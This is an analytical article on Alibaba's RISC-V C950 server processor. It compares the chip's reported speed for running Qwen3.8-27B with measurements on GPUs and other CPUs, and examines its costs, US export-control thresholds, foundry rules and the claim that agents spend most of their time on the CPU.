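A model runs locally when it runs on hardware its user controls, without calling a remote service. This is independent of whether it runs natively. A company that rents a C950 server in the cloud would run Qwen3.8-27B natively but not locally. Someone with a gaming PC can run it locally without a RISC-V processor.

A local model can run on a different machine from the one the user is working at. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) describes running the model on a DGX Spark and using it from a laptop over a private network. This still counts as local because he controlled both machines.

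### From phones to servers

Memory capacity determines which machines can hold the model. According to Unsloth, Qwen3.8-27B needs 16 to 19 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and 7 to 8 at 1 bit.

A high-end phone has 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory, some of which the operating system and apps need. It could hold a 1-bit version of the model, which is much less accurate. Phone memory delivers about 80 gigabytes per second, so even this version would produce ten tokens per second at best. A laptop needs about 24 gigabytes for a 4-bit version, more than most have. A workstation, a powerful desktop computer for one person, often has one or two large graphics cards. A company's server usually sits in a machine room, and staff reach it over the internal network.

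Alibaba presents the C950 as a server design and has forecast only servers, so "locally" here most likely means on a shared machine on a company's premises. A 64-core C950 chip could also go into a desktop computer, as the 64-core SG2042 did when the Chinese company Milk-V sold it on a desktop board.

### Measured speeds on other machines

There was no C950 server to test, so Alibaba's figure of 30 tokens per second can only be compared with measurements of other machines. Some of these measurements are for the older Qwen3.6-27B, but that should make little difference to speed. In *Qwen3.8-27B · INT8 W8A16 · BF16 MTP*, lued (2026) compared the two models' structures and found the same layers and dimensions.

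lued ran an 8-bit version on two RTX 3090s, graphics cards from 2020 with 24 gigabytes each. *Qwen3.6:27b Local Evaluation* covers a single card of the same type. infosave, in *Qwen3.8-27B → CMF*, tested Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the RTX 5090, and a small Mac. Migdał, in *Qwen3.6 27B is the sweet spot for local development*, and Willison both used MacBooks with Apple's M5 Max chip. Hugging Face's *Accelerating Qwen3.6 on Intel® Core™ Ultra Series 3 with DFlash* covers an Intel chip for laptops. At the expensive end, Alauda used eight of Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators.

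Speeds are for each user, and a dash marks a setting without a figure.

| Machine | Model and precision | Prompt (tokens) | Users | Speculative decoding | Tokens per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | Qwen3.8, 4 bits | 2,300 | 1 | Off | 46 | infosave |
| RTX 5090 | Qwen3.8, 4 bits | 2,300 | 1 | On | 57 | infosave |
| RTX 5090 | Qwen3.8, 8 bits | – | 1 | Off | 33 | infosave |
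| One RTX 3090 | Qwen3.6, 5 bits | Short | 1 | Probably off | 35 | *Local Evaluation* |
| Two RTX 3090s | Qwen3.8, 8 bits | 1,024 to 128,000 | 1 | On | 42 to 70 | lued |
| MacBook, M5 Max | Qwen3.8, 4 bits | Short | 1 | Off | Up to 30 | Willison |
| MacBook, M5 Max | Qwen3.6, 8 bits | – | 1 | Off | 18 | Migdał |
| MacBook, M5 Max | Qwen3.6, 8 bits | – | 1 | On | 32 | Migdał |
| Mac mini, M4 (GPU) | Qwen3.8, 4 bits | – | 1 | Off | 5.8 | infosave |
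| Mac mini, M4 (CPU only) | Qwen3.8, 4 bits | – | 1 | Off | 3.7 | infosave |
| Intel Core Ultra Series 3 | Qwen3.6, probably 4 bits | Short | 1 | On | 22 to 38 | Hugging Face |
| Eight Ascend 910B4s | Qwen3.6, 8 bits | 8,000 | 4 | On | 31 | Alauda |
| C950, 64 cores (Alibaba's figure) | Qwen3.8, – | – | – | – | 30 | |

The 32-millisecond delay behind the Ascend figure must be the time per token. A 128-token answer took 5.6 seconds, including 1.5 seconds before the first token, which leaves about 32 milliseconds for each token. Alauda instead treats the delay as the gap between groups of about three tokens, which would give each user more than 90 tokens per second.

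Alibaba left out the settings that determine which rows are fair comparisons. If the C950 ran a 4-bit version for one user with ordinary decoding, the closest match is Willison's MacBook. He got 15 to 30 tokens per second from a 17-gigabyte file on the MacBook and a DGX Spark. The Spark's memory limits it to 16 with that file, so the higher speeds must come from the MacBook. The single RTX 3090 and the RTX 5090 at 46 tokens per second would also be reasonable comparisons. Under those settings, the C950 would be about as fast as a top laptop and slightly slower than a six-year-old graphics card.

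If the C950 used speculative decoding, its 30 tokens per second should be compared with the rows marked "On", and it looks less impressive. The Intel laptop chip reached 38 on programming tasks with speculative decoding. Hugging Face reports speedups of 3.1 to 5.5 times, which implies that the Intel chip would generate only about 7 tokens per second without it. AMD advertises up to 24.5 for Qwen3.8-27B on its Ryzen AI Max+ 395, a chip for laptops and small desktops. That chip's memory delivers 256 gigabytes per second, enough for 15 tokens per second with a 17-gigabyte file, so the 24.5 probably includes speculative decoding too.

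These results depend on software as well as hardware. infosave's fastest 4-bit run without speculation reached 49.4 tokens per second, using only about 42 per cent of the RTX 5090's memory bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes per second. Migdał quotes another RTX 5090 owner who got 50 tokens per second from a larger 6-bit version, with 123,000 tokens of context. With software as efficient as ivanusto's on the DGX Spark, the card should reach 80 to 100 tokens per second at 4 bits, about three times the C950's reported speed.

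The Mac mini is a useful comparison because its CPU and GPU share the same memory. The CPU alone reached almost two thirds of the GPU's decoding speed. So a processor without a GPU is not at a great disadvantage when decoding for one user, provided its memory is fast enough.

The machines differ much more in prompt processing. On lued's two cards, the first token took 0.8 seconds for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, 4.9 for 8,192, 20.7 for 32,000 and 107 for 128,000. The cards could process a prompt of about 3,000 tokens in Alibaba's 1.9 seconds. The Mac mini's GPU processed a prompt at 20.8 tokens per second, so it could process only about 40 tokens in that time.

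### Server processors with matrix instructions

The C950's natural competitors are server processors from Intel, AMD and Arm's licensees. There appears to be no published speed for Qwen3.8-27B on any of these that has matrix instructions. In the closest test, Lenovo Press (2026) ran Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits on Intel's Xeon 6 processors, using Intel's AMX matrix instructions. With one to eight users, the 72-core and 96-core versions gave each user nearly 30 tokens per second and the first token within 0.2 seconds.

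The Xeon server matches Alibaba's figure with a model that takes up nearly the same amount of memory. The model's eight billion parameters occupy 16 gigabytes at 16 bits, and Qwen3.8-27B occupies slightly more in a typical 4-bit file. At 30 tokens per second with a single user, the Xeon server reads about 480 gigabytes of parameters per second, and the C950 would need to read about 510. Established server hardware therefore already handles about this much memory traffic.

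The larger model needs more than three times as much arithmetic per token, and the processor has to unpack the model's 4-bit numbers. Lenovo's servers also hold two processors, and Lenovo Press doesn't say whether the test used both.

Tuned software is essential here too. LMSYS (2025) wrote AMX routines for SGLang and compared the result with llama.cpp, another widely used program. SGLang decoded 2 to 4 times as fast and produced the first token 6 to 14 times sooner.

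Older or badly configured servers are far slower. lu_zero got 7.3 tokens per second on an Ampere server processor, and bkataru, in *Qwen 3.5 35B MoE Showcase*, got 5.6 on an older 16-core AMD processor. Both used a mixture-of-experts Qwen model with only 3 billion active parameters. Qwen3.8-27B uses nine times as many parameters per token, so both machines would produce less than one token per second if they processed parameters at the same rate.

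C950 servers will face stronger competition by the time they arrive. AMD's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes the EPYC 9006 series, which has up to 256 cores and 16 memory channels. With the fastest modules it supports, its memory bandwidth is 1,638 gigabytes per second, more than three times what the C950 would need to generate 30 tokens per second at 4 bits.

### One user and sixteen users

A GPU serving one user spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. In *Qwen3.5 27B Latency and Throughput*, Marie (2026) tested an older Qwen model of the same size on three Nvidia GPUs. With one request at a time, storing the weights in fewer bits increased speed more than extra computing power did.

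Batching uses this idle arithmetic capacity by computing the next token for several users together. Reading the parameters takes as long for 16 users as for one, but the arithmetic grows with the number of users. Each step takes roughly as long as the slower of the two.

This example uses a 17-gigabyte model file and 56 billion operations per token, with all hardware running at peak speed. The GPU has the RTX 5090's memory bandwidth and does about 210 trillion operations per second. The C950 chip reads 510 gigabytes per second from memory. The table gives two possibilities for the C950 because its number of matrix engines is unknown.

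| | GPU | C950, one engine | C950, eight engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the parameters | 9.5 ms | 33 ms | 33 ms |
| Arithmetic for 1 user | 0.3 ms | 7 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Arithmetic for 16 users | 4.3 ms | 112 ms | 14 ms |
| Total speed, 1 user | 105 tokens/s | 30 tokens/s | 30 tokens/s |
| Total speed, 16 users | 1,690 tokens/s | 143 tokens/s | 480 tokens/s |

On the GPU, each of the 16 users gets 105 tokens per second, the same as one user alone. With one matrix engine, the C950 can't do the arithmetic fast enough, and each user's speed drops to 9 tokens per second. With eight engines, each user keeps the full single-user speed of 30 tokens per second, but the total is still less than a third of the GPU's. More engines wouldn't help at this number of users because memory is already the limit.

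On real systems, each user's speed drops as more users join. In Unsloth's test of a 4-bit version, a single user got 133.7 tokens per second, while 64 users got 68.9 each, for a total of 4,407.

Part of the loss occurs because users share the model's parameters but each conversation needs its own KV cache. With 16 users at 10,000 tokens each, the 16-bit caches add about 10.5 gigabytes to the data read at every step. In the example, this would cut the GPU's speed from 105 to about 65 tokens per second for each user. Together with the parameters, the caches would also nearly fill the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes of memory.

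### Memory, power and cost

Server processors can hold much more in memory than graphics cards. After loading the 8-bit model, lued's two graphics cards had room for 266,537 tokens of conversation, about one request of the maximum length. A server with 768 gigabytes could hold about 40 such conversations at 16 bits, but reading them all for each new token would take more than a second at 510 gigabytes per second.

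*Why EPYC 9175F's 512MB L3 Cache Accelerates MoE Inference* compares the prices of two systems for running a trillion-parameter model: about $15,000 for a 768-gigabyte CPU server and $150,000 to $200,000 for four Nvidia H200 GPUs. This is a good argument for running Qwen's 2.4-trillion-parameter model on a CPU, but a poor one for Qwen3.8-27B, because the smaller model fits on an RTX 5090, which cost $1,999 at launch.

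Power consumption doesn't clearly favour processors either. The RTX 5090 has a limit of 575 watts, and the larger Xeons in Lenovo's test are rated at 500. At full power with one user, the graphics card uses about 12 joules per token, and one Xeon running a much smaller model uses about 17. Batching greatly reduces the energy per token. With 128 users, the 96-core Xeon produced 8 million tokens per kilowatt-hour, or 0.45 joules per token, but the wait for the first token rose to about two seconds.

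There appear to be no public figures for the C950's power consumption, licence fees, or chip or server prices, so its efficiency and value for money are unknown.

A local machine has to compete with the low prices of hosted services. Artificial Analysis, in *Qwen3.8 27B* (2026), lists $0.50 per million input tokens and $3.00 per million output tokens. A machine that writes 30 tokens per second continuously for a year produces 946 million tokens, worth about $2,800 at that price. If a C950 server cost $15,000 and served one conversation at a time at that speed, it would need more than five years to produce output worth its purchase price, even with free electricity. If it served 16 users at a combined 480 tokens per second, it would need about four months. Hosts also charge for input, which would shorten both periods, but few organizations would keep a server that busy in either case.

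### What the model can do

Qwen3.8-27B is strong for its size, especially at programming and operating computers. According to the Qwen team's model card, it scored 61.7 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software engineering tasks, compared with 53.5 for Qwen3.6-27B. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests computer use, the score rose from 63.9 to 84.3. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, it rose from 24.0 to 30.8, which is still well below the 40.0 scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

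The card also lists a score of 53.4 for Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. Qwen3.8-27B scores higher, but its lead is less certain than it appears because the Qwen team corrected faulty tasks and tested the other models on the corrected set, but used the officially reported score for Opus. Three of the card's other benchmarks are the team's own.

Qwen3.8-27B also did well in independent tests. In August, it scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index of nine tests, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, as Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Qwen3.6-27B scored 38 on the same index, according to Qubrid. Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its index, which lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score to 20. The median comparable model scores 11 on the new tests.

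Much of this ability depends on long reasoning. On the newer index, the score falls from 20 at the highest reasoning level to 18 at medium, 16 at low and 10 with reasoning off. At the highest level, an average task took 28.8 minutes on a hosted service that produced 64 tokens per second. At 30 tokens per second, it would take about an hour.

Willison's experience was similar. He asked for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, and the model used 22,276 tokens for reasoning and 3,223 for the answer, which took 21 minutes. The result was the best pelican drawing he had got from a local model. With reasoning off, the model produced a worse one in just over two minutes. It also explained how logins work in one of his software projects, and wrote and tested a short program for him. He recommends starting with low reasoning or none.

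He did all this with a 4-bit version, so the model is still useful after quantization, though some of its answers change. Unsloth found that its own 4-bit version and the 16-bit original had the same most likely next token 92 to 97 per cent of the time. For lued's 8-bit version, the figure was 99.4 per cent. The C950 may therefore not match the published benchmark scores.

### The case for and against a processor alone

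Privacy is the most common reason to run a model locally. Migdał mentions companies' sensitive data and personal medical information, and adds that nobody can withdraw a model that runs on the user's own machine. A hospital could summarize patient records without sending them to another company. A local GPU would protect the records just as well, so privacy is an argument for local hardware in general.

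The reasons to do without a GPU are mainly practical. Some sites have no accelerators, or lack the space and power to add them. If people use the model only a few times a day, a dedicated GPU would be idle most of the time, while a server processor can do other work between requests. AMD recommends its server processors for small and medium models alongside general workloads. This argument is strongest for companies that already own suitable servers, but nobody owns a C950 server yet. A buyer would need other reasons to choose one, such as its speed with databases, and could then treat the language model as an extra.

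AMD, which sells both CPUs and GPUs, also writes that GPUs become more efficient and cost-effective as models grow, volumes rise and response times become critical. Lenovo Press makes its case for CPUs using models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and up to a dozen or so users. Qwen3.8-27B is much larger than those models.

Agents are a poor fit for a machine that is slow at processing prompts. In Artificial Analysis's tests, the model processed 77 input tokens for every token it generated, though software can reuse earlier results for repeated text.

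The C950 is better suited to work that can wait. Suppose an office wants to summarize 100 documents of 5,000 tokens each overnight, with 500 tokens per summary and reasoning off. At 30 tokens per second, writing the summaries one after another takes 28 minutes. Reading the documents takes about 15 minutes with eight matrix engines at half their peak speed, or almost two hours with one.

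## Export controls and Alibaba's reasons for designing processors

US export controls restrict which advanced chips Chinese companies can buy and which ones foreign factories may make for them. This gives Alibaba a reason to design its own processors. RISC-V helps with only part of the problem, because a processor also needs a core design, a factory and software.

### Four kinds of dependence

**Instruction set.** RISC-V removes the need for permission from Arm, Intel or AMD to build a processor.

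RISC-V is a free instruction set, but it doesn't come with a fast core. In December 2022, the Financial Times reported that Arm would not sell Alibaba its fastest server cores because it expected the US and British governments to refuse export licences. Alibaba already had an Arm server processor, the Yitian 710, but it lacked a faster core. The C950 gives Alibaba a fast core of its own, though companies that license it now depend on Alibaba instead of Arm. Alibaba also needs software to lay out the circuits, and American companies dominate that market. The US blocked sales of such software to China for about six weeks in 2025.

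If TSMC makes the chip, as unnamed sources suggested in March, Alibaba depends on a Taiwanese company that has to follow US rules. Using RISC-V doesn't change that. Production in China is also limited. *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip* (Zhang, 2026) quotes an analyst who named design software and extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, as China's main bottlenecks.

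Linux and the main compilers are open source, so a foreign supplier can't easily withdraw them. But the C950's matrix engine uses private instructions, which tie licensees to XuanTie's software.

### How US rules reach a factory in Taiwan

Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required licences to send chips above certain performance limits to China. Under the foreign direct product rule, this also covers chips that foreign factories make with US technology, software or tools. Making advanced chips requires US technology, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), so the rule applies to TSMC. Taiwan plans to align its regulations with the rule, according to Chuang's *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (2026).

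On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the licence requirement also applies to foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). Alibaba therefore can't avoid the requirement by having controlled chips delivered to a data centre in another country.

### The computing-power threshold

The US measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP):

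TPP = TOPS × bit length of the operation

The calculation adds up the performance of all the processing units on the chip and uses the precision that gives the highest result. Nvidia's H200, for example, performs 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so its TPP is about 15,800. At 16 bits it does half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so its TPP is the same.

A rule in the Federal Register (2023) introduced the current categories, 3A090.a and 3A090.b. Both categories also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the silicon's area in square millimetres.

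| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Below a TPP of 4,800, the limits apply only to chips designed or marketed for data centres, which would include a server processor. BIS last changed its chip rules in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no new performance limits among the changes, so the earlier limits still appear to be in force.

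The next table applies the formula to a hypothetical 64-core C950 on a single piece of silicon. It uses the reported 8 TOPS per matrix engine and leaves out the vector units. The numerical precision for the 8 TOPS figure is unknown, so the table has a row for each plausible precision.

| Precision of the 8 TOPS | TPP with 64 engines | TPP with 8 engines |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 2,048 | 256 |
| 8 bits | 4,096 | 512 |
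| 16 bits | 8,192 | 1,024 |

With eight engines, the chip stays below 1,600 at every precision and would not be controlled. The 64 cores' vector units don't change this, because together they would add about 210 if each processed 512 bits per clock cycle at 3.2 GHz.

With 64 engines, the chip's classification depends on its precision and size. At 16 bits, it would exceed 4,800 and fall under 3A090.a. At 8 bits, it would fall under 3A090.a if it were no larger than about 690 square millimetres, and under 3A090.b if it were larger. Current machines can't print a single piece of silicon much larger than 850 square millimetres. At 4 bits, a chip larger than 640 square millimetres would fall under neither category.

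A licensee could also stay below the limit by including fewer engines. If each engine's 8 TOPS is an 8-bit figure and the vector units add 210 to the TPP, a chip with 21 engines, or about one for every three cores, has a TPP of 1,554. It would process long prompts at about a third of the speed of a chip with 64 engines.

The limits don't cover the bandwidth of ordinary memory, which mainly determines decoding speed for a single user. A C950 with eight engines could therefore reach 30 tokens per second without being a controlled chip. Determining whether the C950 is controlled would require the number of engines, the precision of the 8 TOPS figure and the chip's area, but Alibaba does not appear to have published any of them.

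### What a foundry has to check

A foundry can't easily verify the TPP of a customer's chip. Its contract may forbid it to analyse the design files, and according to BIS, the performance is hard to work out from them. The earlier guidance told foundries to be suspicious of chips with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, but BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits. A customer could order chips with just under 50 billion and have another company combine them in one package.

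Since January 2025, a foundry has had to presume that any advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a. This covers processes of the 16/14-nanometre generation and newer, so it includes a 5-nanometre C950. The 2025 rule allowed three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is on a list of approved companies, such as Apple, Nvidia and MediaTek, or qualifies as "authorized". Companies with headquarters in China are ineligible for either status.
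- The foundry packages the chip itself outside China and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff.
- An approved packaging company makes the same attestation. TSMC is one of these companies.

BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), leaves fewer of these options for designers from countries that need a licence for AI chips, including China. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, the rule sharply reduced the use of approved packagers to stop Chinese firms from obtaining chips through shell companies in third countries. At best, Alibaba can still rely on a low transistor count.

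A 64-core C950 may well have too many transistors for that. The 128-core Yitian 710 has 60 billion, and Amazon's 64-core Graviton3 has about 55 billion. Splitting the processor into several pieces of silicon wouldn't help, because the limit applies to the whole package. TSMC might therefore need a US licence to make a 64-core C950 for Alibaba even if its TPP were only 512. Alibaba could much more easily have a small test chip with a few cores made, so the March statement that it had "verified" the design at 5 nanometres is weak evidence that it can have the full processor made on that process.

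The rule concerns the designer of the chip, who may not have designed the core, so a Taiwanese or European licensee could perhaps have a C950 chip made as an authorized designer. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to apply for approval from April to 31 December 2026. After that date, an applicant counts as authorized for only 180 days while it waits for a decision.

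The controls have already affected XuanTie's licensees. Sophgo, the Chinese company that designed the SG2042 and SG2044, was among 16 companies that BIS added to its trade blacklist in January 2025. TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo in 2024, after a chip it had made for Sophgo apparently turned up in a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

It is less clear how strictly the US enforces the rules for foundries. A member of the House of Representatives has called on the government to enforce them, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. A Chinese foundry might be willing to make the C950 without US approval, but US controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many advanced chips it can produce.

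### Proposals to restrict RISC-V itself

Some American politicians want to go further and restrict work on RISC-V. In October 2023, several members of Congress from both parties urged the Biden administration to act, arguing that China was using the open collaboration to get around US controls and build up its own chip industry. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted to require Americans to get an export licence before working with Chinese organizations on RISC-V. In April 2024, the Commerce Department told Congress that it was reviewing the risks.

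No restriction appears to have followed by early December 2026. Morrison Foerster list none among the changes in the November rule.

A ban would be hard to make effective because US export rules generally don't apply to published information, and the RISC-V specification is public. RISC-V International also moved its legal home from the US to Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about political interference. The US could still stop American engineers from helping to develop future versions. This might slow Chinese firms, but it would also reduce American influence over a standard that US companies use. Microsoft and the US chipmaker GlobalFoundries became senior members of RISC-V International in 2026, according to 网易.

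Such a restriction would probably matter less to Alibaba than losing access to an advanced foundry. Alibaba already has the published instruction set and a finished core design, and both would still work.

### The case for a processor that customers can tailor

Alibaba promotes the C950 as flexible, saying that customers could tailor it to their own use of AI models, according to Bloomberg Law. TrendForce, citing CNBC, reported that DAMO Academy credited this flexibility for the C950's claimed lead of more than 30 per cent over some mainstream products. Neither report names those products, and a tailored chip should beat a general one at the task it is tailored to.

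The Standard quoted a similar argument, that RISC-V lets designers add their own instructions and pay little or nothing in licence fees. A cloud company might add one for compressing data. Arm allows custom instructions on only a few of its cores. But the freedom to change a RISC-V core belongs mainly to its designer. A C950 licensee can choose the cache sizes and whether to connect a matrix engine, while deeper changes would presumably require XuanTie's cooperation.

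### Do agents spend 90 per cent of their time on the CPU?

Alibaba also argues that AI agents need fast processors. Besides generating text, an agent runs programs, searches documents and opens web pages, and a CPU does most of the work in these tasks. In July 2026, DAMO Academy's Meng Jianyi said that tools running on the CPU accounted for up to 90.6 per cent of the delay in an agent's workflow, according to 快科技's *CPU重回C位！玄铁在RISC-V上搞出空间多线程* (2026).

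The 90.6 per cent figure almost certainly comes from *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI* (Raj, Wang and Krishna, 2025). The researchers, from Georgia Tech and Intel, timed five kinds of agent on a server with a 48-core Intel processor and an Nvidia B200 GPU. The figure is the highest they found, in a system that answers questions by searching 305 gigabytes of web text. Searching took 6 to 8 seconds per question, while the language model took less than half a second.

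This system used an exact search, which compares the question with every stored passage. The researchers chose it because in earlier work it had given more accurate answers than an approximate search, which skips most passages and is usually much faster. On three sets of programming tasks, running code took 43.8, 64.7 and 78.7 per cent of the time. These figures are more relevant to the coding agents that Alibaba's announcement emphasized.

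A faster processor can't shorten all of this time either, because some of the agents searched the web or sent calculations to the online service WolframAlpha. The study counts this as tool processing on the CPU, but the processor spends much of that time waiting for a remote server.

A more direct test found modest gains from faster cores. In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) raised the clock speed of an Intel processor's main cores from 2.5 to 5.5 GHz. This made the CPU's part of the work 1.154 times as fast with one agent and 1.341 times as fast with eight. Assuming that part of the work speeds up in proportion to the clock and the rest does not speed up at all, about 24 per cent of the time depended on clock speed with one agent, and 47 per cent with eight. Clock speed still helped more than any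 other setting they tested. Faster cores help more when a server runs many agents, which is how a cloud company would use the C950.

The 90.6 per cent figure is also a better argument for pairing a fast CPU with a GPU than for doing without the GPU. The tools took up so much of the time because a very fast GPU ran the model. If a C950 server ran the model as well as the tools, at Alibaba's reported speeds, the model would need about 8.6 seconds to produce a 200-token answer. If the search still took 8 seconds, its share of the total time would fall to 48 per cent.

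Others in the industry also expect agents to increase demand for CPUs. According to 网易, several research firms and CPU makers predict that AI servers will go from one CPU for every four or eight GPUs to one for every GPU. The forecast is plausible, although CPU makers have a financial interest in it.

XuanTie is also developing a form of multithreading for agents, in which one core works on several programs at once. Usually these programs compete for the core's resources, so one customer's work can slow down another's. 快科技 reports that XuanTie's version gives each program a fixed share, which makes delays more predictable. But with fixed shares, a program can't use resources that another leaves idle. 快科技 connects this work with Kunminghu V3, an open-source RISC-V core, and does not mention the C950.

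### The analysts' reply

According to TrendForce, analysts interviewed by CNBC saw the main benefit of the XuanTie processors as a more resilient supply at a time when computing capacity is scarce. They did not expect the C950 to add much to Alibaba's revenue because manufacturing capacity was limited.

AI computing was in short supply. Alibaba Cloud was raising its prices for it by up to 34 per cent when the C950 appeared, CnTechPost reported. US policy on Nvidia's chips had also changed repeatedly. Since January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security has considered licences for chips such as the H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to Baker McKenzie. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of its US sales. Sellers must also ensure that production for China doesn't take foundry capacity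 from US customers.

Renting chips abroad has become harder too. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence for controlled chips if they know a data centre will use them to supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is the combined performance of roughly 760 H200s. Recommendation systems for online shops are exempt, which helps Alibaba's retail business but not its Qwen team.

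A second source of processors is useful under these conditions, and the C950 could reduce Alibaba's dependence on Intel, AMD and Arm. However, US policy could still interrupt the chip's supply if TSMC makes it, and the C950 does not replace the GPUs that Alibaba needs for training models.

### Zhenwu and the two sales figures

Alibaba has T-Head's Zhenwu accelerators for training. In November 2026, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was using T-Head chips to train its next Qwen model, according to TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026). Training requires far more arithmetic than answering a single user's question, so training on T-Head chips matters more for Alibaba's independence from Nvidia than running a finished 27-billion-parameter model on a CPU.

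T-Head says its newest Zhenwu chip, the V900, is about three times as fast as the previous M890. Zhang reported that mass production should begin in the first quarter of 2027 and that Zhenwu chips have more than 650 corporate customers. Systems with the M890 have already run Qwen3.8 models. Downing noted that T-Head had not published even a theoretical peak speed for the V900, so outsiders can't calculate its TPP either.

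T-Head had delivered 470,000 chips by February 2026, and its annualized revenue exceeded 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion), according to TrendForce. Some reports wrongly attribute these deliveries to XuanTie.

XuanTie's own figure is much larger but covers a different business. In October 2026, Meng said customers had shipped more than 6 billion chips with XuanTie cores, according to TMTPost's *阿里达摩院孟建熠：玄铁芯片目前已经稳定出货超60亿颗* (2026) and 网易. Most of these chips are for embedded uses, such as wireless connections, displays, audio and security, where a small processor controls one device.

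XuanTie's partners are preparing to mass-produce server accelerators and chips for server management, networking and storage. A XuanTie core in these products typically assists the server's main processor. The 6 billion chips show that XuanTie can license small cores on a huge scale, but they are weak evidence of demand for the C950.
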